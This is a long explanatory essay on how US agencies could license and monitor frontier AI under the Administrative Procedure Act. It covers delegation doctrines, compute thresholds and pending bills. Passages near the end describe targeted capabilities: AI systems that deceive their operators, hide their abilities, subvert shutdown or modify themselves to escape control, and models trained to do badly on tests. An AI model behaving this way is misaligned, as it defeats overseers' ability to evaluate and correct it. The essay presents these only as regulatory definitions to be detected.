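# Federal Rulemaking for Frontier AI: Licensing, Monitoring and the Administrative Procedure Act

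## What agency rules are and where frontier AI oversight stands

In federal rulemaking, a US government agency turns a statute into detailed, binding requirements. Congress usually writes the statute in broad terms and leaves the details to the agency. For example, the Environmental Protection Agency decides how much arsenic drinking water may contain, and the Federal Aviation Administration decides what a manufacturer must prove before a new airliner carries passengers. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 governs most of this work. It sets out how agencies make rules and decide cases, and how courts review both.

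Suppose Congress did the same for the most advanced AI and passed a law with one operative sentence: no one may train a dangerous AI system without permission. A developer could not tell from that sentence which systems are dangerous, whether it needs permission before training starts or only once the system passes some threshold, who grants permission, or what proof is required. An agency would have to answer these questions in writing, for companies with strong reasons to contest the answers and plenty of money for lawyers. No agency has that job today because Congress has passed no such law, but several members have proposed bills that would create it.

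### The Act of 1946

The APA grew out of a long dispute over the New Deal. In the 1930s Congress created new agencies to regulate stock exchanges, broadcasting and labor relations. Critics, prominently the American Bar Association, objected that the same officials wrote the rules, investigated violations and judged the cases. Congress passed a strict bill to restrain the agencies, but President Roosevelt vetoed it in 1940. His veto message pointed to the unfinished report of a committee under the attorney general, which had been studying how agencies worked since 1939. The committee reported in January 1941, and after the war Congress used its findings to write a compromise, which President Truman signed in June 1946. The act let agencies keep wide powers but required them to act openly, give reasons for their decisions and submit to judicial review.

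Under the Act, an agency is nearly any federal authority other than Congress and the courts. The Supreme Court held in 1992 that the President is not an agency. This matters because much of the federal AI policy of 2025 and 2026 has come directly from the White House. A President can direct agencies by executive order, but needs power from the Constitution or a statute to bind a private company.

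The Administrative Procedure Act divides agency work into rulemaking, which sets policy for the future and usually covers a whole class of people or firms, and adjudication, which settles the position of a particular party. Agencies ordinarily make binding rules through notice and comment. The agency publishes a proposal, takes written comments from anyone, answers the significant ones and issues a final rule with an explanation. Procedure in adjudication varies much more. Where another statute calls for a hearing on the record, the agency holds something close to a trial. In other cases, an exchange of letters may be enough.

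A person or company harmed by an agency's action can usually challenge it in court. A judge will set the action aside if the agency went beyond the power Congress gave it, skipped a required step or failed to give adequate reasons. Lawyers call the review of an agency's reasons arbitrary-and-capricious review, after the wording of the Administrative Procedure Act.

### One threshold in four legal forms

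Lawmakers and officials have four ways to give legal effect to a limit of 10^26 arithmetic operations for training an AI model, and a developer's position would differ under each.

Congress could write the threshold into the **statute**. A company that trains a model above 10^26 operations without a license would then break the law, and arguing that a different number would have been wiser would not help it. But the threshold would be hard to change. If engineers learn to get the same abilities from a tenth of the computation, Congress would have to pass another law to lower it.

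Congress could instead forbid the unlicensed training of any "dangerous AI system" and delegate to the Secretary of Commerce the power to define the term. The Secretary proposes a limit of 10^26 operations, takes comments and publishes a **legislative rule**, which binds the public as firmly as a statute. A company that trains at twice the limit can't defend itself by showing that its model turned out harmless, unless the Secretary wrote such an exception. It can challenge the rule itself by arguing that the Secretary lacked the power to issue it or ignored important evidence. The Secretary can change the limit later by repeating the procedure.

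Suppose that, under the same delegation, the Secretary skips the rulemaking procedure and posts a memo saying that the department will generally regard any system above 10^26 as dangerous. The memo is **guidance**, a statement of how officials read the law that does not itself bind anyone. To penalize a company whose system is at twice that figure, the department would still have to prove from the statute and the evidence, not from the memo, that the system is dangerous. In practice, few firms with billions at stake would risk defying the memo. Guidance draws suspicion because an agency can use it to get most of the effect of a rule without asking for comments.

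The number could also appear in a single **license**. A company applies to train a model, and the department examines its plans and grants permission on condition that the run stops at 10^26 operations. Granting the license is adjudication, and the limit binds only that company. The next applicant may get a different limit, though it can demand an explanation. The Supreme Court confirmed in 1947 that an agency can build policy case by case without writing a general rule. The Act defines "license" broadly to include permits, certificates, approvals, registrations and charters, so a bill's drafters could not avoid the Act's licensing provisions by calling the permission something else.

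A working system would probably use all four. Congress would set the standard, the agency would fix the number by rule and explain in guidance how to count operations, and officials would apply the rule to one company at a time.

### Frontier models, training compute and superintelligence

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time, so which models qualify keeps changing. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, estimate that such systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and that five to ten American firms make them. They also point out that dangerous abilities often belong to a system of several models and other software rather than to a single model, and that the risk comes partly from the combination. They propose that the law cover companies instead of models, for instance every firm whose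 yearly spending on AI research passes a set amount.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For the main phase of training, engineers estimate it by multiplying the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) by the tokens (fragments of words) in the training text, and then by six. A model with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens requires about 10^26 operations. A data center with 25,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would need about 116 days to perform them. Legislators like the measure because a developer can calculate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model's abilities. California's legislature used 10^26 operations as a threshold in a 2024 bill, SB 1047, and later added a second condition, a compute cost of at least $100 million, so that the bill would not cover ordinary models as computing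 grew cheaper.

The computation used in training is hard to count, though. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the computation used to generate artificial training data, the work repeated when a run crashes and restarts from a saved point, or the learning a model does after release. Each question has several defensible answers, and someone has to choose one. They also report that the later phase of training, in which developers refine a model's behavior, had grown from about 1 percent of the total to between 10 and 20 percent by 2025, which a definition covering only the main phase would have missed.

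Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, though each bill words the definition differently. A regulator who waited for such a system to appear would be too late to license its training, so some legislators target precursors, which are systems with abilities that the law treats as steps toward superintelligence, such as modifying their own functions. The terminology became more confusing on September 29, 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" in federal usage with "Super Intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) confirms. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump also asked Congress to write the new term into law. Under the new usage, even a program that sorts benefit claims counts as super intelligence,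 so a statute about ASI now has to define the term expressly or risk being read to cover every AI system in the country.

### The position in December 2026

No general federal statute requires a license to train or release a frontier model. The main federal instrument on testing is Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, in which Trump told agencies to design a voluntary framework. The order's text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), says developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before they release it to other trusted partners. Officials may not read the order's section on frontier models as authority for mandatory licensing. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts had set 90 days and that the White House put off the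 signing after industry complained of overregulation.

In September six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, an internal checking team, outside auditors and oversight by independent board members. Trump called it morally binding, but Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, found no deadline for the auditors to finish.

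Congress has three serious bills before it, MONITOR, SAFE and FRONTIER. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). California, New York and Illinois have enacted their own frontier AI laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then will lapse, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them, and Trump will still be able to veto them.

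### Why people disagree

Much of the argument is about timing. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026), the senator sponsoring MONITOR, draws on the example of social media, where Congress left the companies to regulate themselves. He considers that a failure and expects a worse one with AI. Hashim and colleagues worry about delay in the bills too. They consider SAFE's biggest problem to be that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost at once. Lawsuits could delay the measures further.

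Others are more afraid that officials will write rules before they understand the subject. In September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, a model that gets better answers by using more computation on each question after training is over. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the bill's central threshold, so the bill, had it become law, would have missed an important new kind of model from the start. They expect companies to design around any such threshold, and regulators with little technical expertise to respond with expensive audits that make nobody safer.

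This is a strong argument against a fixed compute number but a much weaker one against regulating at all, and Ball and Ramakrishnan don't use it to oppose all regulation. They think a regulatory regime's main task, at least for now, is to help the public and the government find out how large the risks are. That suggests requiring reports and disclosure before imposing prohibitions. But an agency that can only collect information could learn of a serious danger and have no power to stop it.

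The Trump administration's stated objection is more about cost than knowledge. Its December 2025 order (Federal Register, 2025) sets the goal of a "minimally burdensome" national framework and creates a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.

The fear of unaccountable officials that produced the APA applies to the present arrangement at least as much as to the bills. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered", using a classified benchmark of their hacking abilities, and the order gives companies no rights they could enforce in court. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order doesn't define "covered". It also mentions that the administration, separately from the order, required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber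 capabilities. Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR's licensing scheme as, in effect, a formal version of what the administration already does. If they are right, someone who distrusts official discretion might prefer a licensing statute, with published criteria and a route to court, to a voluntary system in which officials can still pressure a company in private.

These worries are hard to address together because the same procedure affects all of them. A comment period takes months, but it is one of the main ways an agency learns what it doesn't know, even if most of the expertise sits with companies that have an interest in the outcome. It also commits officials to public reasons that a judge can check. An agency that skips it can act sooner, but it knows less and leaves more to the judgment of whoever holds the office. SAFE's sponsors have tried to compromise by giving the Secretary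 broad discretion in an emergency and setting a slower timetable for nearly everything else.

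## What power Congress would have to give the agency

A federal agency can make binding rules only on subjects that Congress has assigned to it by statute, a grant that lawyers call a delegation. A company challenging the Commerce Secretary's 10^26 limit will therefore often attack the delegation before the number. It can argue that Congress never gave the Secretary so large a power, that the Constitution forbids Congress to give it, or that the Secretary has misread the statute. The Supreme Court has decided a leading case on each argument since 2022.

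### Powers too large for vague words

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance must show clear authorization from Congress, not just a plausible reading of the statute. The leading case is *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act told the Environmental Protection Agency to base emission limits for existing power plants on the "best system of emission reduction". In 2015 the agency decided that this could include moving electricity production from coal to gas, wind and solar, and it set limits that coal plants could not meet just by installing cleaner equipment. Six justices held that Congress had not clearly granted the power to reorganize the industry. They relied in part on the fact that the agency had never used the provision this way and that Congress had repeatedly declined to pass a similar program.

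A year later, in *Biden v. Nebraska*, the Court relied partly on the same doctrine when it stopped the Education Department from canceling about $430 billion of student debt under a power to "waive or modify" loan rules.

The doctrine came up again in February 2026, in the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). President Trump had imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, which lets a President "regulate … importation" in an emergency. Relying on those words, the government had collected more than $200 billion from importers, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026). The Court ruled 6–3 that the statute did not authorize tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that "[t]here is no exception to the major questions doctrine for emergency statutes" (quoted in Reason, 2026). Justice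 Gorsuch added that the President must identify "clear statutory authority for the extraordinary delegated power he claims", as Carolina Journal's *SCOTUS rules Trump cannot impose tariffs using emergency powers law* reports.

However, only Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett rested their votes against the tariffs on the doctrine. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson reached the same result by reading the statute in the ordinary way. The Regulatory Review concludes that the doctrine now looks more tenuous, while The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Roberts Court Rejects Trump's Tariffs* (2026) counts four separate opinions that embrace it in different ways. These assessments are compatible, because most of the justices still accept some form of the doctrine but disagree on how it works. Drafters of an AI statute don't need to resolve the dispute, because clear wording would satisfy every version.

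A licensing rule for frontier training would almost certainly count as a major question, since officials could use it to stop projects that cost billions of dollars. Under *West Virginia*, every licensing bill that Congress has considered and not passed is also evidence that an old statute doesn't already give an agency the power to license AI.

### How much guidance Congress must supply

The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and under the nondelegation doctrine Congress may not pass that power to anyone else. Congress may still give an agency discretion if the statute supplies an "intelligible principle", meaning a policy to pursue and limits to stay within. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes for lacking such a principle only twice, both times in 1935, according to the *Harvard Law Review* case comment *FCC v. Consumers’ Research*. In one of those cases, Congress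 had let the President approve codes of "fair competition" for whole industries with almost no instruction about what the codes should contain.

In *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected, 6–3, a challenge that could have tightened the intelligible-principle test. The commission collects money from telephone companies to subsidize service for people who would otherwise go without. The statute sets no amount and requires only that the funding be "sufficient". The challengers asked the Court to abandon the test, according to Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. They also argued that the payments were taxes and that a power to raise revenue needs a firmer limit, such as a cap in dollars. The law firm Venable (2025) concludes that a statute can limit an agency's power in words instead of numbers.

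Congress doesn't have to put the 10^26 threshold in the statute. It can tell the agency what kind of danger to look for and let the agency set the number. But the Court has said for decades that Congress must give more guidance when it delegates more power, and deciding who may build the most advanced AI is a great deal of power. Three justices dissented in 2025, and two more votes would be enough to make the test stricter.

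The case also bears on bills that rely on private assessors. The challengers objected in part to the role of a private company that helps run the telephone fund. According to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers’ Research*, the Court approved the arrangement because the company gave only non-binding advice and the commission made all the decisions.

### Who decides what the statute means

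For forty years, courts that found a statute ambiguous accepted any reasonable reading by the agency in charge of it. This was called *Chevron* deference, after a 1984 case. The Supreme Court ended the practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), holding that the Administrative Procedure Act requires judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. An agency's view can still persuade them, especially if the agency has held it for a long time and it draws on expertise.

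Congress can still give a future AI regulator discretion under *Loper Bright*, which recognizes that the best reading of a statute is sometimes that Congress meant the agency to choose. Congress can expressly let an agency define a particular term, tell it to fill in the details of a scheme, or use flexible words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The court then decides how far the delegation extends and checks that the agency stayed within it and reasoned properly.

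If a statute requires a license for "frontier models" without saying who defines the term, a judge will therefore decide what it means. Congress can give that decision to the Secretary by writing "frontier models, as the Secretary defines that term by regulation". The Secretary would then define the term within whatever limits the rest of the statute sets.

Very broad grants of power can conflict with the nondelegation doctrine, but judges can avoid the conflict by reading the grant narrowly. *Loper Surfaces in FCC v. Consumers' Research*, from the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group that wanted the telephone scheme struck down, points out that Justice Kagan cited *Loper Bright* while reading the commission's powers as much more limited than the challengers did. The statute survived partly because of that narrower reading. A frontier AI agency could likewise win in court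 but end up with less power than its sponsors intended.

### Two clauses for the same threshold

Suppose Congress wants developers to get a license before training any model with more than 10^26 operations. Its drafters consider a short clause and a long one.

The short clause reads: "The Secretary shall issue such regulations as are necessary to ensure the safe development of artificial intelligence." The Secretary then issues a rule that contains both the license requirement and the threshold.

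The long clause reads: "No person may train a covered model without a license from the Secretary. A covered model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or with another quantity that the Secretary sets by rule at the level that best identifies models capable of contributing to mass casualties. The Secretary shall define by rule how developers count operations."

The short clause is highly vulnerable to a major questions challenge. It never mentions licenses, and a company would argue that Congress doesn't grant control over an entire industry through the word "necessary". The Secretary's best reply is *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), in which the Court let the health department require vaccination of hospital staff under a general power to protect patients' health and safety. But the department had attached conditions to hospital funding for decades, including conditions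 on infection control. A new AI regulator would have no such history. The long clause avoids the argument because Congress itself has required the license.

The short clause would do better against a nondelegation challenge. The Court has upheld instructions to regulate in the "public interest" and to set air standards "requisite to protect the public health", and "safe development" is not obviously vaguer. A court with doubts would probably read the clause narrowly rather than strike it down. The long clause specifies the danger and how the Secretary is to choose the number, so it should pass easily.

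Finally, the clauses differ in how much they leave to a judge's interpretation. Under the short clause, a judge decides independently whether ensuring "safe development" includes stopping a training run before anyone knows what the model can do. If the judge says yes, the Secretary still has a good deal of discretion over the number. Under the long clause, the judge asks only whether the Secretary chose a number for the reason Congress gave and had evidence for it. Without the sentence on counting, a court might also have to settle the disputes over what to count, such as artificial training data.

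The drawback of the long clause is its rigidity. A Secretary who can only adjust a training threshold has no good way to cover models like o1, which rely on extra computation after training. Congress could expressly grant another power, for instance to cover any system that the Secretary finds to present the same danger. That would restore some flexibility, but it would also give opponents something to challenge in court.

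### What existing laws can support

Congress wrote all the existing statutes, like the short clause, for other purposes. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memo, reviews eleven groups of laws and concludes that together they could not support a full system for licensing the creation and spread of frontier models, though several could support parts of one. The government has since tried some of these routes and mostly abandoned them.

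The Korean War-era Defense Production Act came closest. Section 705 lets the President obtain information from industry "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" for the national defense. In his 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden used the Act to require developers of powerful models to report on training, security and safety tests. The Commerce Department was collecting these reports by January 29, 2024, and that September it proposed a rule to make them quarterly. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the department had issued a final rule.

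Officials had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of particular industries, so a permanent reporting duty was already unusual. A license would depart much further from past practice. The Institute for Law & AI describes how the government might use its power to allocate scarce materials to steer chips toward companies that meet safety requirements, or order companies that don't to put different work first. No administration has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, and during the COVID-19 pandemic the government used the Act to get more masks and ventilators made, not to hold production back. A court applying *West Virginia* would notice both facts. Congress also renewed the Act in 2019 for only six years, to September 2025, so anything built on it depends on further renewals.

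Section 708 of the same Act lets the President approve voluntary agreements among companies and gives the participants a defense against antitrust suits. Developers could use such an agreement, which would bind only those who signed it, to share safety information or even to limit how fast they enlarge their training runs.

Export control law already contains a working licensing system. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs it and keeps a list of more than 3,000 items that need a license for export to some or all countries. "Export" includes showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States. In January 2025 BIS issued a rule requiring licenses to export the weights, or learned parameters, of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials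 not to enforce it.

Even if the rule had been in force, it could not have served as a domestic license. A company that trains a model in Texas with American staff, and keeps it there, exports nothing. Export rules also generally don't apply to published software, so a company could avoid controls on its model's weights by publishing them. BIS would have more leverage over a laboratory that employs foreign researchers, but employing them is a poor proxy for danger.

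IEEPA, the statute in the tariff case, expressly mentions licenses, but it requires a declared emergency over a threat that comes at least substantially from abroad. Its main powers reach foreign transactions and property in which foreigners have an interest. It suits a rule like the Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal that American cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models, but not one governing an American company that trains a model for American customers. After February's ruling, an administration that applied it to that company would have to explain why "regulate" covers domestic AI training when it doesn't cover tariffs on imports.

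Existing law provides a fair basis for collecting information and controlling exports, but licensing the training or release of models in the United States would need a new statute.

### What the bills would delegate

The bills of 2025 and 2026 vary widely in how much they would let an agency decide. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would leave very little to the agency. A developer would have to join a federal testing program and hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and could not release an advanced system unless it did. The penalty would be at least $1 million for each day of violation. But nothing in the bill lets the Energy Secretary block a release because a model did badly in the tests. The Secretary would report what the program learned, and Congress would decide whether to create a real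 licensing system.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed by Senator Sanders and Representative Casar, would leave far more to the agency. It would ban superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced AI. After the pause, any company that builds or sells such systems would need a charter from a new department (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026). The department's rules would have to require companies to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

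The FRONTIER Act falls between them. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, traces it to the Great American AI Act, a broader package that circulated in draft in June (U.S. House of Representatives, *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft*, 2026). The package would establish in statute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models (U.S. House of Representatives, *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*). The July text of the stand-alone bill would instead give the rulemaking to a new under secretary (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

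| Bill | Agency | What it may settle by rule | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Energy Department | A new definition of "advanced" AI, now 10^26 operations, if Congress then enacts its approval | Program within 90 days; plan for permanent oversight within 360; program ends after 7 years |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538) | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | What counts as "advanced" AI, starting at 10^25 operations; plans, reviews and charters | Pause begins at once and lasts until the department has its staff and rules |
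| FRONTIER Act, July text (H.R. 9925) | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Minimum content of developers' safety frameworks; licensing of private assessors; which modifications count as significant; higher coverage thresholds | Main rules within 180 days |

All three bills state their central powers explicitly, so the major questions doctrine poses little threat to them. The nondelegation doctrine is a bigger concern for the Sanders–Casar bill. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the secretary would have total authority to define "advanced" AI and could adjust the threshold over time. The government's lawyers could point to the starting figure of 10^25 as guidance, and to the dangerous capabilities that Sanders and Casar want the agency to remove, such as subverting shutdown commands (*The Ban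 Artificial Superintelligence Act*).

But according to the same summary, the bill provides for up to 20 years in prison, so the secretary's definition would help decide who commits a crime. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Court upheld a law that let the attorney general temporarily add drugs to the list of banned substances. The Court did not decide whether Congress must give more guidance than usual when violations carry criminal penalties, because that law gave enough guidance even if it must. The bill's sponsors would be wise to spell out the secretary's criteria just as fully.

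FRONTIER gives much more guidance. It defines a catastrophic risk partly by the size of the harm, which must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. It requires the under secretary to set thresholds that cover the models and developers that present such a risk and no others. But the under secretary may only raise the thresholds. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computation, the stated aim would require a lower threshold, and after *Loper Bright* courts are unlikely to read "increase" as permission to lower it.

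The July text also contains a drafting error. The provision granting the power to change the compute threshold cites "subsection (l) of section 2", but section 2 numbers its definitions and has no subsection (l). Judges usually correct obvious errors like this, but a well-funded opponent would still raise it.

FRONTIER expressly requires notice and comment for each of its regulations. The Administrative Procedure Act would normally require that anyway, but the clause would make it harder for officials to use the 180-day deadline as a reason to skip public comment. The Sanders and Casar summary mentions neither a procedure nor a date for the first rules. The Administrative Procedure Act would supply the procedure by default, but it would not set a date.

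The newer proposals would grant powers that no court would infer from general statutory language. Hashim and colleagues report that the House draft of the SAFE AI Act would let CAISI require companies to set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, keep to those limits, and maintain specified levels of human oversight, which they read as, in effect, a power to ban fully automated AI research. The draft would also place government evaluators inside the companies. Schiff's MONITOR Act, in the Senate, would require approval before release. Representative Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and has no binding federal safety standards. SAFE's limit on the pace of progress most needs a written standard, because without one an agency could set almost any pace in the name of safety.

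The bills also differ in what happens if the agency does nothing. Under the Sanders–Casar bill the pause would continue, so a President could prolong it by leaving the department's posts empty. FRONTIER itself requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and that requirement would take effect after a year with or without regulations. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill forbids developers to release an advanced system unless they participate in the testing program, but it is unclear what happens if the Energy Secretary never sets up the program. A court would have to decide whether the ban applied to every developer or to none.

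## Defining precursors of superintelligence in a rule

An agency with power over superintelligence or its precursors has to define which systems its rule covers. This is harder than defining a pollutant, because nobody has a superintelligent system to examine. The Sanders–Casar bill (H.R. 10538) goes furthest of the current proposals, so it shows the problem most clearly.

### The definitions before Congress

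The bill would ban two kinds of system. According to Stan, the text introduced on September 23, 2026 covers any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A system has to meet only one of these criteria, so a narrow model that can design a pathogen might count even if it is bad at everything else, as Ganglani (2026) points out in *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

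The first summary from the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, was broader. It included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains, or that someone could easily modify to do so. OpenAI released its Astra model on September 3, the day Sanders announced the ban. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the company's president said Astra might be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence. That term usually means AI that equals human reasoning, so a ban on systems that match humans could have outlawed Astra the day it was released, while a ban only on systems that exceed humans would be less likely to cover it.

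The Hawley–Blumenthal bill in the U.S. Senate is narrower. It treats a system as superintelligent only if the system has, or could easily gain, all three of these characteristics: it can work autonomously for long periods toward broad objectives, it can match or exceed humans in most domains, and it may be able to modify its own functions in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control". A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), sets a higher threshold for performance, describing superintelligence as AI smarter than humans at *all* cognitive tasks.

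Even "most" is hard to apply. Suppose an agency lists 100 tasks, of which 60 involve mathematics, programming or writing, and a model beats humans at exactly those 60. The model exceeds humans at most tasks, but if the agency sorts the same tasks into ten domains and those three subjects are each one domain, it exceeds humans in only three of the ten. The agency also has to choose which humans to compare the model with, since a model can beat the average adult at contract law and still lose to a good contracts lawyer.

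Roll Call reports that Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Stan uses milder terms, saying that the sponsors' summary lists self-modification as a warning sign. An agency can respond to a warning sign with an inspection, but under a ban, a developer whose system can modify itself has already broken the law.

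Taken literally, all three characteristics are very broad. A model that explains undergraduate chemistry gives some help to a would-be weapons designer. Any competent chatbot can write a convincing lie, and plenty of ordinary software updates itself. The agency's rule would have to add limits.

### Fair notice

The agency also has a constitutional reason to be precise. Under the vagueness doctrine, which comes from the due process clause of the Fifth Amendment, courts refuse to enforce a law so vague that it doesn't give ordinary people "fair notice" of what it forbids, or so open-ended that officials can enforce it however they like.

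Judges tolerate less vagueness in criminal laws than in business regulation, partly because a company can study the rules and ask the agency what they mean. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court said that a law is easier to uphold if it punishes only people who knew what they were doing, and that officials can cure some vagueness by issuing narrower regulations. Both points matter for H.R. 10538, under which individuals could face prison and companies could face what its sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which Ganglani explains as dissolution by a court.

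The ban on systems able to destroy humanity looks most exposed to a vagueness challenge. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes with "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had been imagining a typical version of each crime and guessing how dangerous it was. The Court did not object to standards such as "substantial risk" when a jury applies them to what a defendant actually did. Prosecutors would argue that the ban also applies to something real, a particular AI system, but their evidence of the danger would still be a forecast, and experts disagree widely about such forecasts.

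### Four places to draw the line

An agency could define its target by the outcome it fears, by a capability that shows up in a test, by training compute, or by the size of the developer.

| Line | Known before training? | Measurable? | Main way around it | Fair notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome: could disempower humanity | No | Only by indirect evidence | Dispute the forecast | Poor |
| Capability: reaches a set score in a test | Only as an estimate | Yes, with errors | Train the model to do badly in the test | Good, if the agency publishes the method |
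| Compute: above 10^25 or 10^26 operations | Yes | Yes, from company records | Get the same ability from less training | Very good |
| Developer size: revenue or spending | Yes | Yes, from accounts | Work through a smaller company | Very good |

The two thresholds that a developer can check in advance are the least informative about danger. The outcome threshold describes exactly what legislators fear, but a developer can't use it to decide whether to start a training run.

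Developer-size thresholds serve mainly to spare small firms the paperwork. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed SB 53, the frontier AI law that California later enacted, by raising the revenue threshold for a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million and excluding models below the compute threshold. But revenue is a poor guide to a developer's ability. By 2025, Safe Superintelligence, a startup founded to build safe superintelligence, had raised billions of dollars and had no product to sell. A threshold based on research spending, as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, would be more likely to cover it.

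The most workable rule probably combines a compute threshold with a capability test. A developer can tell before training whether a model will exceed the threshold and need testing, and the test then determines whether the model is a precursor.

### Counting the operations

The six in the usual estimate, 6 × parameters × training tokens, is the number of operations for each parameter and token. Processing a token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameters afterward takes about four more. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

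6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

This is over three times the 10^25 threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill and about a third of the 10^26 threshold in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, so the first bill would pause work on the model and the second would not cover it. To reach 10^26 with the same number of parameters, the developer would need about 42 trillion tokens. The example is close to Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released for anyone to download in 2024, so the lower threshold covers systems well behind today's best.

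The formula can also overstate the training compute of models that use only some of their parameters for each token, as many large ones now do. For a model with 2 trillion parameters that uses 100 billion at a time and trains on 15 trillion tokens, counting every parameter gives 1.8 × 10^26 operations, which is above both thresholds, while counting only the parameters in use gives 9 × 10^24, which is below both. The second figure is the better estimate of the work the chips did, so a rule should specify that only the parameters in use count.

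Even an accurate count of the main training phase leaves out three things:

- **Later training.** If the main phase takes 8.5 × 10^25 operations and later refinement makes up 20 percent of the total, the total is about 1.06 × 10^26. The model crosses the higher line only if the rule counts both.
- **Distillation.** A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one. A model with 30 billion parameters and 5 trillion tokens of such material needs 9 × 10^23 operations, less than a tenth of the lower line. It may inherit much of the larger model's skill, but the formula ignores the computation that went into the larger model.
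- **Inference**, the computation a model uses to answer questions, on which models like o1 rely. Our 400-billion-parameter model needs roughly 8 × 10^11 operations for each token it produces. If it works through a problem for a million tokens instead of a thousand, it uses a thousand times as much computation, but its training figure stays the same.

An agency could count later training fairly easily, and it could add the larger model's computation to a distilled model's total. Inference is harder to count because it depends on what customers do after release. Because of these gaps, a low computation figure doesn't prove that a model is safe, but it can still help an agency decide which models to test first.

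### Hard cases for a capability test

The agency has to specify a baseline before it can test for a capability. For weapons uplift, it could give one group of volunteers the model and another only the internet, then compare how well they do on harmless tasks that need similar skills. The rule would have to state how large a difference counts as uplift.

The main choice in defining deception is whether to cover a model's capacity or its behavior. A model that bluffs at poker on request has the capacity to deceive, as does one that writes a fake phishing email for a company's security training. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill uses the narrower term "scheming behavior", which means deceiving the system's own designers or operators, for example by hiding its abilities or trying to subvert a shutdown mechanism. That definition is much closer to the danger and would not cover bluffing at poker on request.

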